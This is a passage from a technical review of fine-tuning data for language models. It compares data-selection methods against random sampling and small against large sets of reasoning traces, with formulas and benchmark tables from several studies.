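| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | Llama 3.1 8B | 326,154 and 939,344 | Flat between the two mixtures | Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 |
| Software repair | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0 to 60,000, probably counting repeats | After 48,000 | Song and colleagues |
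| Learning from a document | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100 to 9,625 | After about 1,000, still rising | Wu and colleagues |

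## Whether the gain comes from the number of examples or the choice of them

Most of those curves come from training sets that grew by random sampling, so each larger set had more useful examples and more useless ones. A team that picked its examples well might have reached the same scores with far fewer. Researchers can test this with data selection, which uses an automatic score to choose a subset of a larger pool. They can fix the number of examples and change only which ones they use.

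Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, did this at the scale of a real assistant's training data. They took nearly everything from the sources of the Tülu 2 mixture, instead of a sample, to build a pool of 5.8 million examples. Open-Orca makes up 71% of the pool, Flan V2 17% and Code Alpaca 0.3%. From this pool they selected sets of 10,000 to 2.5 million examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each for two epochs. Their seven tests were MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TyDi QA, HumanEval, AlpacaEval and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages included in the prompt.

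### How the methods score an example

Plain random selection keeps the pool's proportions, so about seven in ten examples come from Open-Orca. Balanced random selection draws equally from every source. When a small source runs out, its unused share is divided among the others.

Perplexity methods score an example by the base model's loss on it. One version keeps the examples with the highest loss, and another keeps those in the middle of the range. IFD, short for instruction-following difficulty, compares two losses on the same response:

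$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

The numerator is the model's loss on the response given the prompt *x*, and the denominator is its loss without the prompt. A high ratio means the prompt does little to help the model predict the response, and the method keeps the examples with the highest ratios.

These scores don't depend on the task the model will later perform. The other methods start from queries, a few sample items from the target test or something like it. LESS compares gradients, the directions in which each example would move the model's weights, and selects examples that would also lower the loss on the queries. It needs three passes of gradient computation over the pool, which took so much compute that Ivison and colleagues could run it only on a subsample of 200,000. Embedding methods use a separate model that places texts with similar content close together.

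RDS+, the team's own variant of an older method, takes its measure of similarity from an ordinary language model. Llama 2 7B reads each example in the pool and produces a hidden state for every token, a list of 4,096 numbers from its last layer. RDS+ combines these into one vector **e** with a weighted average. For an example of *L* tokens with hidden states **h**₁ to **h**_L,

$$\mathbf{e} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i \mathbf{h}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

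Later tokens get more weight because each token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that token. In an example of 100 tokens, the last token has a weight of about 2% and the first about 0.02%.

RDS+ produces a vector for each query in the same way, then measures the cosine similarity between every query **q** and every pool example **e**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert}$$

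The last step selects examples round-robin. For each query in turn, the program adds the most similar example left in the pool, cycling until the set is full. GSM8K has eight queries, so each accounts for 1,250 of 10,000 examples.

To build one set for all seven tests, the program scores each pool example for each test by its highest similarity to any of that test's queries. It then takes the best remaining example for each test in turn. When Ivison and colleagues averaged the scores across tests instead, the final result dropped from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities are higher for GSM8K's queries than for AlpacaEval's, so averaging would probably fill the set with arithmetic examples.

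### Ten thousand chosen examples against 326,000 random ones

The table shows average scores on the seven tests. For the sets of 10,000, the team used the query-based methods to select examples separately for each test and trained a different model for each. For the sets of 326,000, which match Tülu 2 in size, the team evaluated a single model on all seven tests.

| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
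|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2 mixture | – | – | 49.5 |

At 326,000 examples, only RDS+ and one of the embedding methods beat balanced random selection. IFD did worst, largely because its SQuAD score fell to 17.0, although on AlpacaEval it came second, behind RDS+ with Arena Hard queries. Most methods also did worse when selecting from the larger pool. The small pool is a sample of the large one, so the large one has at least as many good examples, and a method whose results fall must be picking the wrong ones.

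Selecting examples with RDS+ worked well. A model trained on about 6% of the pool (326,000 examples) scored 50.8, against 50.9 for one trained on all 5.8 million. With more than a million selected examples, the score was higher than with the full pool. Some of the examples left out must therefore have been useless or harmful for these tests. But scores also rose between 326,000 and more than a million selected examples, so the number of examples still mattered.

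Individual tests are more revealing than the averages.

| Training set | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random | 17.4 | 46.9 | 26.8 | 15.1 |
| 326,000 random | 18.0 | 52.2 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| 326,000 balanced random | 21.8 | 51.5 | 32.2 | 43.2 |
| 10,000 chosen by RDS+ for that test | 33.9 | 47.5 | 32.4 | 53.5 |
| 326,000 chosen by RDS+ for all seven | 35.2 | 50.2 | 35.1 | 45.6 |

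On GSM8K, training on 33 times as many random examples (with 33 times as many updates) raised the score by 0.6 points, while selecting the original 10,000 examples for GSM8K instead of at random raised it by 16.5. By the pool's proportions, the large random set should contain about 22,000 examples from CoT, the dataset of worked reasoning that greatly improved GSM8K scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison, against roughly 700 in the small random set. The additional CoT examples may have helped so little because few of them resemble grade-school arithmetic, or because the 300,000 other examples taught the model a different way of answering. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. CoT also includes GSM8K's own training problems, and RDS+ very likely selected many of them, so its score of 33.9 probably overstates the gain in general arithmetic.

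On MMLU, by contrast, adding more random examples raised the score by 5.3 points, while choosing 10,000 examples for it added only 0.6. In the large sets, random selection beat RDS+. This makes sense if the score depends on the number of relevant examples. Flan V2 gave the best MMLU score among Wang and colleagues' twelve datasets, and most of the pool comes from Flan V2 and Open-Orca, which builds on the same tasks. Random sampling therefore picks up many examples relevant to MMLU but very few relevant to GSM8K.

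The coding results fit the same explanation. A random sample of 326,000 examples should include about 1,100 from Code Alpaca, while a balanced sample of the same size includes all 20,022. The HumanEval score rises from 25.7 with the random sample to 32.2 with the balanced one.

RDS+ also depends on a large pool. With 10,000 examples chosen for GSM8K from the pool of 200,000, the score was only 20.9, compared with 33.9 when they were chosen from the full pool. Building a small training set this way therefore still requires collecting millions of examples first.

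Those ten thousand examples are enough to teach a single skill fairly well. The model trained on 326,000 examples beats the seven specialists on six of the tests, but only by 0.5 to 2.7 points, and it loses to the chat specialist on AlpacaEval by almost eight points. The large set's main advantage is that it gives one model all seven skills.

Ivison and colleagues trained on each selected set only once, so differences of a point mean little. Their GSM8K scores are also comparable only with one another, since they report 22.7 for the Tülu 2 mixture and the original Tülu 2 report gave 34.0.

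Selection uses compute too. By the team's formulas, running RDS+ over the pool takes about 190 times as much compute as training on 10,000 examples and six times as much as training on 326,000. They find that selection saves enough training compute to make up for this only from about 326,000 examples upwards, where random selection would need much more training to reach the same score. A smaller model could do the scoring with less compute. Across eight trained models, sets chosen by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for sets chosen by Llama 2 7B.

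### When the queries don't resemble the tests

The queries for RDS+ came from the same distributions as the tests, an advantage the Tülu 2 team's mixture lacked. When Ivison and colleagues replaced those queries with real conversations from WildChat, RDS+ lost most of its gain over balanced random selection, which averaged 47.5. Its average fell from 50.9 to 47.8, and its GSM8K score fell from 35.2 to 24.8.

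RDS+ did much better with a different set of outside queries. It averaged 50.4 using Arena Hard, a collection of difficult prompts from crowdsourced chats. The team concludes that good queries can produce a dataset that generalises to unseen tasks, but the results from their second pool suggest this is too optimistic.

This pool contained 4.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 3. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 939,000 examples selected from it, the same number as in the Tülu 3 mixture.

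| Training set | GSM8K | HumanEval | TyDi QA | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 89.7 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Balanced random | 76.0 | 87.2 | 68.8 | 87.4 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 74.3 | 83.8 | 67.4 | 85.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RDS+, test-like queries | 77.6 | 83.8 | 72.1 | 90.2 | 80.2 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, Arena Hard queries | 78.7 | 75.7 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 84.5 | 67.3 |

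The model trained on data selected with Arena Hard queries has the best chat score in the table but the worst average, more than seven points below random selection. Selecting for difficult chat prompts apparently left out much of what the reading tests require.

Both kinds of random selection beat the hand-built Tülu 3 mixture, but the seven tests leave out much of what Lambert and colleagues built the mixture to do. None of them measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or follows precise formatting instructions, and the mixture has about 141,000 examples for those two skills. By the pool's counts, a random sample would contain only about 54,000 safety examples and 6,000 for precise instructions. A balanced sample would contain plenty of both, so it might do well on tests of those skills, but nobody ran such tests.

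These "random" baselines also involve some selection. The Tülu team had already chosen which datasets to consider, so a random sample of the pool reflects those choices. Balancing the sources is a further choice.

The random set's high GSM8K score is evidence that the number of examples matters. About 60% of the pool is mathematics, so the random set should contain about 567,000 mathematics examples, against 334,000 in Tülu 3. It scores seven points higher than Tülu 3 on GSM8K but seven points lower on HumanEval, and only 3% of the pool is code. The extra mathematics comes mostly from one collection, which may resemble GSM8K more closely than the rest, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematics scores stop improving after a few thousand examples.

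### Automatic scores against chance

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested selection for general chat, where there is no target test to supply queries. The study fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four datasets (Flan, Dolly, Alpaca and WizardLM's set of rewritten prompts). It compared random subsets with four strategies: keeping the longest responses, keeping those GPT-3.5 rated highest, selecting by IFD, and using DEITA, which combines a learned quality score with a check for variety.

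DEITA was the only strategy that consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as the sets grew. On Dolly, IFD was the best strategy at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a small trial would not have shown which strategy to use for a larger run. The best strategy also differed between tests, and at the largest size, strategies that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse on IFEval.

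Another problem is that selecting examples with IFD can cost more than training on all of them. Running IFD over the WizardLM set would cost about $427 in rented hardware, while training on the entire set would cost $216. For Alpaca, the figures are $111 and $16.

Diddee and Ippolito also tested whether choice matters at all by sampling randomly from only the examples that none of the strategies had picked. In most comparisons, these samples did worse than everything else, including ordinary random samples. The scores therefore do help find valuable examples, but an ordinary random sample usually contains enough similar ones to do nearly as well.

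Results on larger pools are similar. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) replicated several methods in which a model scores data without outside help, using two datasets of about a million examples each. Nearly all of the methods struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. Variety in the data mattered more than quality, and filtering by length improved results most reliably.

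Later results cast doubt even on selecting examples by length. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, selected 40,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture to train Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the examples with the longest responses gave an average score of 73.6 over four tests, compared with 67.6 for a random set. But when they selected 70,000 examples from a different pool for a 16-billion-parameter model, the longest responses gave an average of 74.2 and the random set 82.6. RDS+ was no better than random selection in either experiment.

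*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the rankings keep changing. Earlier comparisons often varied both how a method represents examples and how it picks them at the same time. Nayak and colleagues tested the two separately on Llama 2 7B, with 500 to 10,000 examples from a subsample of the Tülu 2 pool. When every method used the round-robin rule, LESS did best on BBH, TyDi QA and a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ was best on GSM8K at every size.

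They also sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the queries and trained on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, training on nearer bands reliably gave a lower loss on the queries. With RDS+, loss was only weakly related to distance, and for BBH the farthest band gave the lowest loss. But a lower loss didn't always bring a higher test score. When they switched the pool to Olmo 3's instruction data, RDS+ matched or beat LESS.

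Selection helped most when the sets were small. Random subsets often caught up as the sets grew, and they must eventually, because selection and random sampling give the same set once they take the whole pool. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ kept its lead over balanced random selection up to 2.5 million examples. Their pool was much larger and contained a lot of data that wasn't needed for their tests.

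### Filtering a large mixture

Using selection to trim a mixture is a more modest aim than replacing it. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) combined the Tülu 3 mixture with SmolTalk, a more conversational set of about 1.04 million examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled every example by task and rated its prompt and response. The team then kept the best-rated examples from both datasets.

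The team first tested filtering on samples of 100,000 examples each from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. Filtering for quality alone left 80,000 examples and lowered the HumanEval score below that of either sample. The filter had removed too many examples of some tasks, such as requests for information, which fell to 12% of the set from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. The team then relaxed the quality threshold slightly for neglected tasks, which restored 3,000 examples, and applied the new recipe to the full datasets to create TuluTalk.

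| Llama 3.1 8B trained on | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 sample | 100,000 | 65.9 | 10.5 | 50.6 | 66.0 | 48.1 |
| SmolTalk sample | 100,000 | 67.7 | 7.9 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 48.9 |
| Both samples, quality filter | 80,000 | 66.6 | 8.3 | 48.8 | 64.4 | 48.3 |
| Both samples, quality and task filter | 83,000 | 69.5 | 8.3 | 51.2 | 63.9 | 48.6 |
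| Full Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 74.4 | 12.3 | 58.5 | 74.1 | 50.3 |
| Full SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 74.8 | 10.4 | 54.5 | 74.5 | 51.4 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 56.5 | 74.8 | 51.6 |

TuluTalk is 14% smaller than Tülu 3 and 23% smaller than SmolTalk, and it has the best average of the three. Its lead over SmolTalk is only 0.2 points on this base model, but it also came first on four others, so the lead probably isn't luck. Tülu 3 is still slightly ahead on MATH and HumanEval. The main results don't include a control that randomly mixes the two sources with the same number of examples as TuluTalk, so some of TuluTalk's advantage may come from combining two datasets with different strengths rather than from the filter.

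Djuhera and colleagues conclude that quality "rather than sheer quantity" drives the gains, but their own table doesn't really support this. Going from the Tülu 3 sample to the full mixture raised GSM8K by 8.5 points and HumanEval by 7.9. Going from the filtered 83,000 examples to the full TuluTalk raised both by about five points and IFEval by almost eleven. No filter in the table changed scores nearly as much. The larger sets also meant more training updates, so the additional unique examples may not account for the whole gain, but a tenfold increase in data that had already passed the filter clearly helped.

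TuluTalk is also about 800 times the size of LIMA. The filter dropped almost 60% of the two sources' combined examples but left an average of about 67,000 for each of the 12 task types the team labelled. A set of 1,000 examples, however good, would average about 80 per type.

A dataset can be cut much further with little loss in average score. Shu and colleagues took two million examples that the Chinese company Ant Group had used for its Ling models, and trained a 16-billion-parameter base model on 70,000 of them, or 3.5%. With a random 70,000, the model averaged 82.6 on GSM8K, MMLU, MBPP and BBH, compared with 83.3 when trained on the full set. With their best selection method, a refinement of RDS+, it averaged 84.0, but that figure uses the better of two settings for each test. With one setting throughout, the average was 83.3, the same as for the full set.

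For that model, 96% of the data added almost nothing to the four scores, although its GSM8K score was already above 90 and had little room to rise. But 70,000 examples is still 70 times as many as LIMA's 1,000. Diddee and Ippolito trained general models on 1,000 examples, but they ran no mathematics or code benchmarks. All the sets that matched a full mixture on mathematics and code were far larger than 1,000 examples.

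## Small and large sets of long reasoning traces compared

LIMO and s1 are the obvious exceptions, with large gains on AIME24 from 1,000 examples or fewer. But their examples are long reasoning traces, and one trace can contain as much text as a dozen or more ordinary examples. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), later published as the conference paper *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (2026), reports an average of about 11,600 tokens per trace in a sample of 12,000 from its OpenThoughts3 dataset.

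At that length, one trace has about as many tokens as 15 LIMA examples. A thousand traces total 11.6 million tokens, three times as many as all 96,913 responses in SuperNI, one of the larger sets in Wang and colleagues' comparison. A set of 1,000 traces therefore has few examples but a fairly large number of tokens. The extra tokens don't widen its coverage, though, because all the tokens in a trace concern the same problem.

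Guha and colleagues tested whether trace length matters by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on shortened versions of the 12,000-trace sample. In one version they cut self-reflection, the passages that begin with phrases like "but wait". In the others they discarded every trace above a certain length.

| Training traces | Average tokens | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
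| None (starting model) | – | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Full traces | 11,593 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| Up to 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 22.0 | 79.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 18.3 | 74.6 | 42.6 | 31.7 |
| Up to 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 16.7 | 70.2 | 32.3 | 26.9 |
| Self-reflection removed | 328 | 5.0 | 61.8 | 31.5 | 19.2 |

The length limits leave fewer examples and probably easier problems, so those rows mix several effects. The last row is a cleaner comparison because it keeps the same problems and removes 97% of the text. Training on what remained left the model worse than it was before training on three of the four tests. Removing that much text must have cut a lot of useful working along with the self-reflection, so the result is better evidence for the value of the working as a whole than for self-reflection in particular.

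### Building OpenThoughts3

The team ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose a data recipe, one stage at a time. For each option, they produced 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They kept the best or most scalable option and moved to the next stage. They used DeepSeek-R1 to generate the traces until the stage that compared teacher models. They held out four other tests, including AIME 2025 and a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, to avoid tuning the recipe to them.

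The table below shows some of the comparisons. Every recipe in a row uses the same number of examples, so differences within a row come from the recipe. The starting model averages about 31.2 on the same eight tests.

| Stage | Options compared | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Code questions | Best and worst of 27 sources | 38.8 and 21.6 |
| Mixing code sources | Best two and best sixteen | 41.3 and 36.4 |
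| Filtering mathematics questions | By length of a model's answer and by a simple text classifier | 41.9 and 35.6 |
| Answers per science question | Sixteen and one, without duplicate questions | 36.2 and 35.0 |
| Filtering mathematics answers | Random choice and checking by a GPT model | 41.6 and 40.0 |
| Teacher for code | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 and 42.3 |

The choice of questions had the largest effect. Training on traces for the worst code source, a set of database queries, lowered the model's average by almost ten points, even though DeepSeek-R1 had written all the answers. Repetition may explain part of the drop, since the team repeated questions from any source that had fewer than 31,600.

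Mixing more sources made the results worse, which seems to contradict the emphasis on variety in LIMA and s1. The two best code sources were programming contests and code golf, in which people solve a task with the shortest program they can. All three code tests use contest problems, so each added source probably made the training data less like the tests. Two sources may not be enough for a model meant for everyday programming.

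For code, the best filter kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For mathematics and science, the team had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. These filters raised the average score by about six points for code and four for mathematics compared with choosing questions at random.

The experiment on answers per question matters most for the dispute over size. A set of 31,600 examples with sixteen answers per question contains about 1,975 questions, yet it did about as well as a set with one answer per question. In mathematics, four answers per question worked best and sixteen came second. A dataset can therefore have many traces but nearly as few problems as LIMO.

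No method of filtering answers did much better than keeping them all, which is consistent with Muennighoff and colleagues' decision to leave wrong solutions in s1. But the benefit of verification may depend on the student model. In the project's first dataset, verification lowered the 7B model's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32B model's from 62.1 to 64.5.

QwQ-32B was the best teacher in all three subjects, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The choice of teacher also has a large effect on results from small sets. On the 1,000 s1 questions, replacing Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's left the AIME 2024 score at 56.7 but raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7 to 60.0. With traces from Claude 3.7, the AIME 2024 score was 40.0.

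For the final set, Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B to generate sixteen answers to each of about 75,000 questions. This gave them 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 are mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. If the other examples are as long as those in the sample, the set contains about 14 billion tokens.

### The same recipe at different sizes

To measure the effect of dataset size, the team trained the same 7B model on larger and larger subsets of OpenThoughts3. These are its scores on the older LiveCodeBench problems, from May 2023 to May 2024.

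| Examples | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 19.7 | 22.4 | 32.6 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 55.4 |

The starting model scored 36.2 on these problems, so training on 3,000 examples or fewer seems to have made it worse at code, and a thousand traces from a good recipe were far too few to improve it. The model may have learned to write long traces before it learned to end them with correct answers.

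The dip at 100,000 examples may come from the training settings. At that size the team raised the batch size from 128 to 512 but still trained for five epochs. The model therefore received at most 977 updates on the larger set, though at twice the learning rate, compared with about 1,200 on the set of 30,000. Only scores on easy problems fell, while scores on medium and hard ones kept rising. Retraining on the same data did not fully explain such dips.

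The next table adds two other large public sets of reasoning traces, Nemotron Nano and AM. Guha and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on each.

| Test | Starting model | OpenThoughts3, 100,000 | OpenThoughts3, 1.2 million | Nemotron Nano, 1 million | AM, 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 55.0 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 28.7 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
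| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 52.9 | 48.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, older problems | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems | 16.3 | – | 51.7 | 42.2 | 40.3 |

The two OpenThoughts3 columns show the effect of size with the recipe held constant. Twelve times as many examples added 12 points on AIME 2025 and almost 21 on the older LiveCodeBench problems, but one point on MATH500 and under three on GPQA Diamond. The model trained on the smaller set was already close to the ceiling on MATH500. The code gain may overstate the effect of size, because the final model scored 64.5, well above the 55.4 the team reports for a million examples, and 200,000 more examples alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

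The three large sets are roughly equal in size, so comparing them shows the effect of recipe, which is even bigger on AIME 2025. OpenThoughts3 leads Nemotron Nano there by 12 points and AM by almost 25. Its better recipe also lets 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples match a million from Nemotron Nano on both AIME contests. On the older LiveCodeBench problems, though, the same 100,000 examples fall well behind both of the larger sets. Only about a fifth of OpenThoughts3 is code, so the subset has perhaps 21,000 code examples.

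In a smaller comparison that separates the two effects even more clearly, the team sampled 31,600 questions from KodCode, a programming dataset, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them again. The model trained on this sample beat the one trained on the full published set of 268,000 on all nine tests, including AIME24 (20.3 against 15.0) and LiveCodeBench (43.9 against 39.1).

Guha and colleagues also trained the 7B model on LIMO and on s1.1, the version of s1 with DeepSeek-R1 traces. They publish these results as a graph without exact figures, and conclude that OpenThoughts3 outperforms the other datasets at every scale. If a thousand examples from a large automated pipeline beat a thousand that researchers chose carefully, the advantage can't come from size. Such a result is still evidence against the idea that careful curation produces something a large pipeline can't.

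The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small sets. LIMO and s1 both reported their main results on a 32B model, and a 7B model probably has less existing ability for a few examples to bring out. The starting model matters in other ways too. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples raised its MATH500 score by 40.6 points to 83.8, a much larger gain than Qwen's, but its final score was still lower than Qwen's.

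The team also chose training settings by trial at each dataset size. For sets of 1,000 examples, it used seven epochs at a batch size of 96, or about 73 updates. Severe undertraining is therefore less likely than in studies with a fixed number of epochs.

### More problems or more solutions

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested the two ways of enlarging a set of traces. They gathered mathematics and code prompts and had DeepSeek-R1 write the responses. Many of the prompts were easy, with responses of 2,000 tokens or less, so they dropped a random share of those. This left 383,000 different prompts, 247,000 in mathematics and 136,000 in code. From these prompts and their responses, they built seven training sets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples with similar distributions of response length, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each.

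Adding prompts and adding responses per prompt both substantially improved mathematics and code scores, but adding prompts helped more. The team kept response lengths similar, so longer traces can't explain the larger sets' advantage. However, the larger sets also involved more training updates, as in most studies of this kind. With every dataset, scores improved from the first epoch to the fifth, then levelled off.

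This seems to conflict with OpenThoughts3, where sixteen answers per question did as well as one answer each to many more questions, but the two experiments had different designs. Guha and colleagues kept the total at 31,600 answers, so they were testing whether extra answers can replace questions, while Liu and colleagues let the total grow. The question pools also differ. OpenThoughts3 takes all its mathematics questions from one source, after heavy filtering, and leaving out some of many similar questions may do little harm. Liu and colleagues drew on three mathematics collections and four for code, so each new prompt is more likely to be a new kind of problem.

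They also found that models that were better after SFT stayed better after a long run of reinforcement learning, but by a much smaller margin. Scores taken straight after SFT may therefore exaggerate the benefit of a larger trace set for a developer who plans to follow it with reinforcement learning.

### Which competition problems need more data

Average scores can hide that extra data helps with some problems and not others. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, sorted the 30 problems of AIME24 into four levels by how well existing models solved them. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that LIMO and s1 used, on sets of 50 to 20,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with correct answers. For larger sets, they tested two public OpenThoughts models built on the same Qwen model, one trained on about 114,000 traces and the other on about a million. Each model tried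 every problem eight times.

| Level | Starting model | After about 1,000 traces | With more traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 50% | Mostly solved | Little room to improve |
| Medium | About 10% | About 90% | Little room to improve |
| Hard | Low | About 25% | Rises with the logarithm of the number, levels off near 65% |
| Extremely hard | Very low | Very low | Still very low |

LIMO and s1 look best at the medium level. The starting model failed every attempt at half of these problems, and training on about 500 traces was enough to reach 90%. The traces could come from any branch of mathematics, and training on algebra alone worked about as well as training on geometry. But they had to be in DeepSeek-R1's style and of normal or greater length. The 1,000 shortest traces worked less well, and so did traces from Gemini. A model can hardly learn geometry from algebra traces, so this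 is good evidence that the traces taught the model a way of working and did not add to its mathematical knowledge.

Hard problems take more steps, and Sun and colleagues explain the slower progress with a simple model. If a solution has *k* steps and the model gets step *i* right with probability *s*ᵢ, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} s_i$$

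If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves a four-step problem about 66% of the time. If more training raises the per-step rate to 97%, the model solves the problem 89% of the time. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore have a large effect on long problems and almost none on short ones.

One AIME24 problem asks for a length in a figure made of a triangle, its circumscribed circle and two tangents. Sun and colleagues split it into four sub-questions. The LIMO model answered each of the first three correctly in at least 87.5% of attempts, but the last in only 25%. Multiplying the four success rates gives 19%, and the model solved the full problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, answered the last sub-question correctly 87.5% of the time and the full problem 75% of the time.

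Models trained on small sets could solve as many AIME24 problems as DeepSeek-R1 when given several attempts. Supporters of small sets can reasonably conclude that the models had the ability after a thousand traces. But the models scored lower on a single attempt, which is all a user who asks once gets, and raising that score on hard problems took far more data.

The four difficulty levels are partly circular because Sun and colleagues sorted the problems using results that included the LIMO and s1.1 models, so "medium" nearly means "solved after training on a thousand traces". The apparent ceiling of 65% also depends on the two OpenThoughts models, whose training data differ from the other sets in more than size. The hard level is small, with only some of the problems from a 30-problem contest. The gains between 50 and 20,000 traces are more reliable evidence because those training sets share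 a source.

Careful selection made a difference of only about one point in these experiments, compared with 13 points between chosen and random examples in s1. The different teacher models may explain the gap. The s1 comparison used Gemini traces, while Sun and colleagues sampled randomly from DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to competition problems, and selection can't help much when nearly every trace in the pool is good.

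### Five thousand traces against 89,000

*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for small sets. It reports that a model trained on 5,000 mathematics traces matches OpenThinker-7B, an early OpenThoughts model whose training data included 89,000 such traces, and that a model trained on 7,500 beats it by 2.5 points. The paper's method, SFTProbe, selects problems before the teacher model writes full solutions, because writing them accounts for most of the expense.

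The teacher begins by writing only the first 100 tokens of its response to each of 192,000 problems. The program then shifts the student's weights a short way in a random direction and measures the loss on those tokens:

$$d_j = L_j^{100}(\theta_0 + \epsilon\,\hat{u})$$

Here θ₀ is the student's original weights, *û* is the direction and ε is the distance. The program sets ε at the point where the loss curve stops bending upwards. A high *d*ⱼ indicates a hard problem, because the loss on hard problems grows faster as the weights move away from θ₀. Within each source, the program drops the easier group.

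For the remaining problems, the teacher extends its response to 1,000 tokens. The program measures the loss on each of these examples under several shifted versions of the student, then groups examples with similar losses. Jin and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that examples in the same group would change the student's weights in similar ways. Sampling evenly from the groups therefore avoids redundant examples. The teacher writes full traces only for the final selection, and the whole process takes 53 times less computation than the OpenThoughts route.

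The student model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as in the OpenThoughts3 experiments. The tests were MATH500, AMC23 (a somewhat easier contest than AIME), AIME24 and AIME25. None of them tests coding, so the result is not evidence that 5,000 traces would be enough for code.

Even in mathematics, the two training sets differ in teacher as well as size. QwQ-32B wrote the 5,000 traces and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 89,000, and Guha and colleagues had already found QwQ-32B to be the better teacher for this student. In another experiment, which gives an idea of how much teachers can matter, Jin and colleagues had six models answer the same 1,000 random problems and trained the student on each set of answers.

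| Teacher | Average of four mathematics tests | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 43.6 | 78.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 37.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 34.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT | 24.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5 | 34.6 |

Guha and colleagues measured the student's average on these tests at 36.7 before this training. A thousand traces from the best teacher therefore added only about seven points, and traces from four of the six teachers made the student worse. LIMO and s1 produced much larger gains in a 32B model. The random sampling of problems may explain some of the difference, but the student's size probably explains more.

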